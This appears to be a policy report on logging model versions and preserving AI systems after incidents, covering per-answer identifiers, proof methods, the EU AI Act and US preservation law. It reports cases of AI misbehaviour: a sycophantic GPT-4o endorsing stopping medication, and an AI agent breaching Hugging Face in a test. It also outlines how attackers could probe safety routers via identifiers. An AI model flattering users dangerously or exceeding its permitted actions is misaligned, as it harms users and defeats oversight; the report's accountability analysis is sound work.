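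The announcements are also scattered. OpenAI's update to make GPT-6 more concise appears under 29 October 2026 in Releasebot's copy of the model release notes. OpenAI's separate ChatGPT release notes have an entry for that day about usage limits, but none about the model. GPT-5.1 Instant first appears in the model release notes on the day OpenAI retired it. Someone trying to date a transcript would have to search both sets of release notes, as well as the API changelog and the company's blog posts.

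OpenAI has mostly stopped keeping the part of the promise about known limitations. When it updated ChatGPT's voice mode in June 2025, it described occasional lower audio quality and unintended sounds. No later entry for an update to an existing chat model, up to August 2026, lists comparable limitations.

Even an entry published on time may not give an investigator enough detail to know what to ask for. OpenAI's note of 22 January 2026 identifies a change to the system prompt but does not include the old or new text. In its note of 10 February, OpenAI promises a more measured tone from GPT-5.2 Instant without saying whether it changed the weights or the prompt. In its post about the revised GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports that answers with a factual error were 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant, which does not show how the new Sol differed from the old one.

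OpenAI's record of disclosing model updates is still much better than in August 2024, when it introduced a new version of GPT-4o with a joke about "bug fixes and performance improvements". But outsiders can't fully judge that record, because they can compare the release notes only with the changes they know about.

### A minimum record for each answer

Release notes describe changes to a product, and an investigator has to work out which of them affected a particular answer. A better record would come with the answer and contain four things:

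- an identifier for the weights
- an identifier for the system prompt
- an identifier for the serving stack, including the router and filters
- the time, in a stated time zone

The provider would also publish a change log with an entry for each identifier, stating when that component went into and out of use and what changed. Separate identifiers are more useful than a single fingerprint because they show immediately whether two answers came from the same weights with different prompts.

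The record has to identify the version behind each message, or each model call for an agent, since a router can switch models in the middle of a conversation. If the software inserts the date or the user's saved memories into the system prompt, the identifier should refer to the template without them. Otherwise the identifier would change for every user, and nobody could use it to tell whether two answers came from the same version. The inserted text should be recorded with the rest of the context.

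A provider would often have several serving-stack identifiers in use at once. Anthropic runs Claude on three types of chip and would need at least one identifier for each. Such identifiers would have been useful in August 2025, when complaints about Claude looked contradictory. If most of the bad Sonnet 4 answers had carried an identifier that appeared on only 0.8% of requests, engineers would have known where to look. Ezell and colleagues likewise want incident reports to state the exact version, partly so that investigators can group incidents caused by the same system.

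Storage is not an obstacle to recording which version produced each answer. At 100 bytes per record, a service with a billion conversations a week and ten answers in each would produce one terabyte of records a week (10⁹ × 10 × 100 bytes).

### A conversation on 27 April 2025

Imagine that someone in California talked to GPT-4o on the evening of Sunday 27 April 2025, and that it praised a dangerous plan to stop taking medication. OpenAI had finished rolling out the sycophantic update two days earlier and changed the system prompt late that night. The user has a transcript with a date and the name "GPT-4o". With a minimum record, two of the answers might have carried these invented identifiers:

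| Time (UTC) | Weights | System prompt | Serving stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April, 04:10 | `w-7c1` | `p-20a` | `s-55e` |
| 28 April, 06:50 | `w-7c1` | `p-91d` | `s-55e` |

The times correspond to 9:10 and 11:50 p.m. on Sunday in California, so nobody would mistake this for a conversation from Monday. The two answers came from the same weights but different prompts. If the change log listed `p-91d` as the emergency patch and `w-7c1` as the April update, an investigator would know which weights to request and that rerunning each answer required a different prompt.

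The record would also rule out two less obvious possibilities. OpenAI tries candidate models on a small number of users before launch, so this user might have been talking to an experimental version. A free user who had reached the GPT-4o limit might also have been moved to a smaller model. The smaller model was presumably GPT-4o mini, since OpenAI announced on 14 May that GPT-4.1 mini was replacing it and would take over when free users reached their GPT-4o limit. In either case, a rerun on the April update would have tested the wrong weights.

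If a second person had received similar praise on Saturday, the investigator could check whether both answers came from `w-7c1`. If they did, those weights would be a more likely cause, though the similarity could still be a coincidence.

The record would not show whether the user's wording or saved memories had encouraged the answer, or how often GPT-4o gave similar answers. To find out, the investigator would still need a counterfactual rerun, which requires an archive. The record also would not show what the patch had changed, unless OpenAI published the two prompts or gave them to the investigator.

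### Checking a provider's claim

A provider could attach the wrong identifier, by mistake or to hide a substitution. The simplest and cheapest safeguard is to publish a hash of the weights, like the one for the archive, when a new identifier goes into use. But the hash alone would not prove that the servers used those weights for a given answer.

To prove which version produced an answer, the provider has to supply evidence from the calculation itself. With TOPLOC, a method from 2025, the provider saves a compact summary of the model's internal numbers with each answer. A checker who has the same weights runs the finished text through them and compares the result with the saved summary, allowing for small differences. TOPLOC uses locality-sensitive hashing, in which similar inputs give similar results, because the usual rounding differences between runs would completely change an ordinary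 hash.

The checker needs the model's weights, which are easy to get if the model is open-weight. For a closed model, the check would have to be done at the provider's offices or by an auditor the provider trusts with a copy. Chauvin and colleagues note that TOPLOC requires much less computation than earlier proofs but still needs the provider's cooperation.

With zero-knowledge proofs, a provider can show which model produced an output without sharing the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash, and later proves that the output came from running those weights on a given input. Anyone can check the proof. But Chauvin and colleagues report that with a method called zkLLM, a proof for a model with 13 billion weights takes several minutes to generate and about 200 kilobytes to store.

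At three minutes per proof, proving one answer in each of a billion weekly conversations would keep about 300,000 machines busy around the clock and produce 200 terabytes of proofs a week. Flagship models probably have far more than 13 billion weights, so proving their answers would take even more computing. Proving one randomly chosen answer in a million is more realistic. A service with ten billion answers a week would then need 10,000 proofs, or about 500 hours of machine time at the same speed. This could discourage a provider from routinely substituting a cheaper model, provided it did not know in advance which answers it would have to prove. However, the sample would almost never include the answer that caused an incident.

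These methods also verify only part of the record. A proof about the weights can include the system prompt, which is part of the input, but it does not show why a router chose those weights or whether a filter altered the answer afterwards. For most incidents, a record signed by the provider and a published hash seem a sensible minimum. A company could still lie, but it would have to put the lie in a signed record before it knew which answers anyone would investigate.

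### Attackers, trade secrets and frequent changes

A detailed change log could help attackers. If a provider announces that its new snapshot resists a particular jailbreak, anyone can try that jailbreak on the older snapshots it still offers. An opaque identifier such as `w-7c1` shows only that something has changed, which attackers can already discover on many APIs by monitoring them for a few dollars a year.

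Identifiers that show which model a request was routed to are riskier. If a safety router sends suspicious requests to a stricter model, an attacker could keep rewording a request until the identifier showed that it had not gone there. ChatGPT has told users which model is active when they ask, so attackers may already be able to do this slowly, but a label on every answer would make it easy to automate.

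The provider could encrypt the sensitive identifiers so that the same identifier looks different in every message, and let an investigator or independent custodian have them decrypted after an incident. Because users could then no longer compare versions themselves, encryption makes most sense for routers and filters. The identifiers for ordinary weights and prompts should stay readable wherever they do not reveal how a message was routed.

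Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason to withhold version identifiers than to withhold explanations of what changed. Competitors might learn from the identifiers how many variants a company was testing, but not how it had trained them. A full account of a change could reveal much more, such as the data or reward signals used in an update. The company can reasonably delay publishing that account, or give it only to investigators who agree to keep it confidential.

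A company that waits until after an incident to explain a change may be tempted to choose a convenient explanation. It could avoid suspicion by writing the full entry on the day of the change and publishing only a hash of it. The entry should include a long random number, since an outsider could otherwise guess the wording of a short system prompt and test each guess against the hash. When the company releases the entry and the number, anyone can check that it has not rewritten them. There should also be a deadline for the release, perhaps 90 days, because the company could otherwise easily postpone it indefinitely.

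The remaining objection is that providers change their systems too often to report everything. Nebius, for example, told the researchers who monitored its API that it makes changes regularly. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, whether to the model or the infrastructure. Deployment software can issue identifiers and record the times of changes automatically, so staff would only have to explain changes that noticeably affect behaviour. Writing a notice for every change would be tedious, and hardly anyone would read them.

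Providers should not rely on intuition to decide which changes those are, since OpenAI wrongly expected the April 2025 update to be fairly subtle. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that providers add logprob tracking to their own tests. This would take few resources and help them find changes that need a closer look, but they would also have to test for sycophancy and other known problems before deciding that a change needs no explanation.

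## Legal duties to preserve a system after an incident

Providers mostly decide which old versions to keep and how to label them. Article 73(6) of the European Union's AI Act is the law that comes closest to restricting this choice. It limits how a provider may alter a system after a serious incident, but on a close reading it requires less than an investigator would want.

### What Article 73(6) requires

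Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to the authorities and then investigate them. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must inform the authorities before "any investigation which involves altering the AI system concerned" in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes.

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems. The Act's Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk, such as screening job applications, scoring credit and prioritising emergency calls. General chatbots are not on the list, so Article 73 would probably not have covered the sycophantic GPT-4o update, Grok's posts about "white genocide" or the Claude Code faults.

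The rule also requires only that the provider notify the authority. The provider does not have to wait for a reply or keep a copy of the old system, so it could give notice, replace the system and delete the old version within minutes. The authority has to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving an incident report, but by then the old version might no longer be available to test.

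Article 73(6) is also weak where a system relies on another company's model. Suppose a company sells recruitment software that sends CVs to a hosted model through an API. The software company provides the high-risk system, so it must notify the authorities. The model's supplier provides only a component, so it could retire the snapshot during the investigation without breaching Article 73(6). To prevent this, the software company would need a contract that obliges the supplier to keep the snapshot.

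### Whether an emergency rollback counts

A provider that rolls back a harmful version is trying to stop the harm, which most people would not call an investigation. The order of the paragraph also supports a narrow reading. It begins with what the provider must do "following the reporting of a serious incident", and a provider normally has up to 15 days to report, so a rollback on the second day could come before the rule applies.

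But the same paragraph requires the investigation to include "corrective action". If a rollback counts as corrective action, it is part of the investigation, and the provider must give notice before rolling back.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) supports this broader reading. It treats "any change that could negatively affect the assessment" as an alteration that requires notice, whether or not the provider made it to investigate. The factors to consider include software updates and configuration changes to the components involved, changes to log files, and anything else that affects the ability to reconstruct what happened. A rollback would almost certainly count because it replaces the component involved. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) likewise reads the draft as prohibiting such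 changes during an investigation unless the provider informs the authorities. How the draft applies to changes made before the first report remains unclear.

The broader reading makes more sense, because a rollback can spoil a later test as badly as a careless experiment can. But guidance cannot change the wording of the Act, and no final version of this guidance seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September, in which the list of relevant factors ends in a placeholder, and took comments until 7 November.

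Under the draft guidance, the cause of an incident also matters earlier, when the provider decides whether to report it. The guidance would limit reporting to cases in which people used the system as intended or misused it in a foreseeable way, and would exclude incidents caused by users' unexpected errors. A provider that blames an odd prompt might therefore conclude that it has nothing to report. Rerunning the incident with an ordinary prompt would be a good test of that conclusion, but the provider could alter the system before anyone outside heard of the incident.

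If the provider does report, the authority will learn little about the version from the form. The draft template, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has fields for the software version, firmware version, serial number and batch number. These suit a medical scanner better than a hosted model, whose weights, system prompt and router can all change separately. The template also covers the provider's remedial action and, in the final report, the cause of the incident, but it has no field for whether the version still exists.

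### A duty with nothing to apply to yet

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the part of Chapter III that determines which systems are high-risk, but not Chapter IX, which contains Article 73. Article 73 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, while the classification rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the combined text.

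Until then, a provider can reasonably argue that no system is legally high-risk and that it owes nobody notice under Article 73(6). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also describes the delay as covering the obligations for high-risk systems and mentions no exception for incident reporting.

Under one of the postponed requirements, a provider's technical documentation will have to identify the version of the system, explain how it relates to previous versions, and list the versions of relevant software. An authority could use this to work out which version to ask for, but the provider would not have to keep that version running.

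### General-purpose models

The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini come under a different part of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025. Article 55(1)(c) covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Their providers must, in the words of the European Commission's draft guidance, "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate.

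Article 55(1)(c) has no equivalent of Article 73(6)'s rule about altering a system. A provider can patch or withdraw a chatbot's model without telling anyone beforehand, as long as it documents and reports the incident. The systems in most recorded cases would therefore have had less protection under Article 55(1)(c) than a CV-screening tool will have under Article 73(6).

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out voluntary commitments that providers can follow to show that they comply. Commitment 9 concerns serious incidents. Its deadlines for a first report are similar to those in Article 73:

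| Type of incident | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement affecting several countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

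If an update was as short-lived as the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and its provider learned of a serious health injury on the update's first day, the provider could still meet the 15-day reporting deadline a week and a half after withdrawing that version.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists what the reports have to contain. The first one covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, and the provider's response and recommendations. The provider then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report includes a root cause analysis, which has to describe the harmful outputs and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. The Commission published a matching template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy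 Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

This list is much closer to what a rerun needs than the template for high-risk systems. The inputs are part of the context, and "the model involved" is at least part of the deployed configuration. But a provider could fill in that item with "GPT-4o", a name that covered several sets of weights. The list also doesn't require the provider to support its root cause analysis with a rerun. If a rollback counts as resolving the incident, the 60 days to complete that analysis begin when the version involved leaves service.

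Providers that follow the code must keep their documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. The documents could include logs, system prompts and change records, but they need not include the weights. An investigator in 2030 might therefore have a careful description of a 2026 model but no way to run it.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July 2026. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, had carried out the breach during an internal test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI also informed the AI Office.

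Naming both models lets the AI Office know what to ask for but does not oblige OpenAI to keep either one. Outsiders have never had access to the second. Herbosch argues that OpenAI had to report this incident but may not have to report future ones. They might, for example, fall under Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. An incident involving only an unreleased model might therefore leave no official record of which version was responsible.

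### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

American courts have forced an AI company to keep evidence on a very large scale, but that evidence was conversations rather than the AI system itself. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for training models on its articles. In January 2025, the parties raised OpenAI's deletion of ChatGPT output records with the court. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Magistrate Judge Wang (2025) ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws might have required it to delete.

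OpenAI objected that the order was sweeping and invasive. Wang refused to reconsider it but told the company later in May that it was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). In June, District Judge Sidney Stein also declined to narrow it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he reasoned some users might delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

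The order did not cover every conversation. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI would not apply the new retention policy to ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or to API customers whose agreements ruled out storing their data. The court lifted the order in October 2025, according to Creative Collaboration's *Judge lifts order requiring OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs* (2025).

The order might have accidentally helped someone investigating the sycophantic GPT-4o. OpenAI normally erases a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it, so a conversation deleted on 27 April 2025 might still have existed on 13 May, when the order took effect. OpenAI would then have had to keep the text, but the order did not require it to keep the model's weights or system prompt.

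The order requiring OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations was reasonable in a copyright case, since the plaintiffs wanted to know what ChatGPT had told its users. In a case about why a chatbot encouraged someone to stop taking medication, the court would need the model version that person used. An order to keep that version would cover a few terabytes of data and very few private conversations, so it would be much less intrusive than the order OpenAI fought. The court would have to issue it before the company deleted the version.

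### Lost evidence under Rule 37(e)

Anyone involved in a federal lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence, even without a special order. Subject to Inquiry, a blog by the law firm McGuireWoods, explains how the federal rules might apply to AI. The duty begins when a party knows, or reasonably should know, that litigation is coming. After that, a routine deletion schedule does not excuse the loss of evidence.

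Rule 37(e) sets out what a court can do when a party loses electronic evidence. The court first asks whether the party should have preserved the evidence, whether it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and whether the evidence can be restored or replaced. If the loss harmed the other side, the court can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". It can impose the harshest penalties only on proof that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. These penalties are telling the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavourable, dismissing the case, or entering judgment against the party.

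The rule could plausibly cover a model version. Rule 34, which governs requests for evidence, includes "data or data compilations" stored in any medium, and weights are data. But a family suing over a harmful conversation would face several difficulties. For example, the conversation might take place in April, the provider might delete the version in June, and the family's lawyer might first write in October.

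The family would have to show that the provider should have expected a lawsuit by June. That would be easy if the provider had already received a complaint about a death, but hard if it had withdrawn the version because of general complaints about its tone. The provider might then argue that its current model is an adequate replacement, but this would be a weak argument if the dispute was about what caused the harmful reply.

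Storing weights is cheap, so a judge might well regard keeping them as a reasonable step, which would help the family. But the family would struggle to prove how much losing the version had harmed their case, since nobody could run it to find out. Intent would be even harder to prove if the provider had withdrawn the version to protect users.

The duty also covers only evidence within a party's "possession, custody, or control". Subject to Inquiry argues that this may include records a company has a right to retrieve from its AI vendor. A clinic that built its own chatbot on an API might therefore have to save its conversation logs, but it would rarely have any right to the vendor's weights. If a family sued only the clinic, the model version involved in the incident could be lost without the clinic breaking any rule.

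No well-known order requires a provider to preserve or produce a particular model version, either in the copyright litigation or in the suits that blame ChatGPT for suicides and other harm. A less publicized order may exist, since disputes over evidence often get little attention and courts seal some of the documents. Courts have rarely had to decide whether a retired model counts as lost evidence, so lawyers on both sides are arguing from rules written for emails and spreadsheets.

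### State laws on frontier models

Three American states have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. The report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and indicate whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could meet these requirements without identifying the model snapshot involved.

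SB 53 also covers only extreme events, such as injury or death caused by a loss of control over a model. Dangerous advice to a single user would usually fall outside it.

However, SB 53 could make a voluntary promise binding. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company's framework included a commitment to keep every withdrawn version for two years, the company would break the law by deleting one after a month. A cautious company therefore has a reason to leave such a commitment out.

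New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time. Both laws mainly require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. The RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and SB 315 also requires annual independent audits from 2028. None of these requirements by itself ensures that a developer keeps the model version involved, so a developer could report an incident and delete the model the next day. An auditor might notice if a company's archive did not match its promises, but perhaps not until a year later.

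Arnold and Llerena argue that the Hugging Face incident shows the need for better rules on sharing information. If a provider doesn't have to report an incident, outsiders may not learn that there is a version worth preserving until the provider chooses to tell them.

### Stopping the harm and keeping the evidence

All these duties have to allow for emergencies, and a provider might fear that any duty to preserve a system would slow its response to one.

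Rolling back a model after an incident usually doesn't destroy the version involved, because a rollback only changes which version receives users' messages. The withdrawn version's weights usually remain in storage, since the company needed a stored copy to load them onto its servers. They disappear later, when someone or an automatic clean-up deletes them to save space. So the provider can switch users to the safer version immediately and cancel the clean-up afterwards.

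The rest of the deployed configuration needs more care, and engineers should save it before switching versions, along with a record of what share of users had each version. This takes no extra time if their deployment software already records these things. Otherwise, they can probably save the most important ones in minutes. In the Grok case of May 2025, the crucial evidence was one instruction, which xAI could have copied before deleting it.

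If even a few minutes' delay would put someone in danger, the provider should switch first and then reconstruct the settings as well as it can. Most incidents leave more time than that. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day.

A saved copy would also make it easier to comply with Article 73(6), which applies to alterations that may affect later evaluation of the causes. If the provider can still run the complete old configuration, it has a good argument that the rollback does not affect that evaluation. It should give notice anyway, because its engineers could be wrong about whether the copy is complete. A short message naming the old and new versions would be enough, and the provider could roll back as soon as it had sent it.

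An order to stop offering a system also does not require the provider to destroy it. The Act defines withdrawal as preventing a system's supply, and recall as returning it to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. An authority can order either and still expect the provider to keep a copy offline.

Restoring a saved copy of the software might not have reproduced Anthropic's token-selection bug of 2025, which appeared or disappeared depending on which other operations ran nearby. For a fault like that, the provider could take one affected server out of public use for a few weeks and leave it running unchanged. This would preserve conditions that a file copy might miss.

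Copying the configuration during a rollback also doesn't help if nobody yet knows an incident has occurred. Anthropic found the false tip to the Philadelphia police 72 days after its model sent it. If the company had replaced that model in the meantime in an ordinary upgrade, no complaint or legal notice would have prompted anyone to save the old configuration first.
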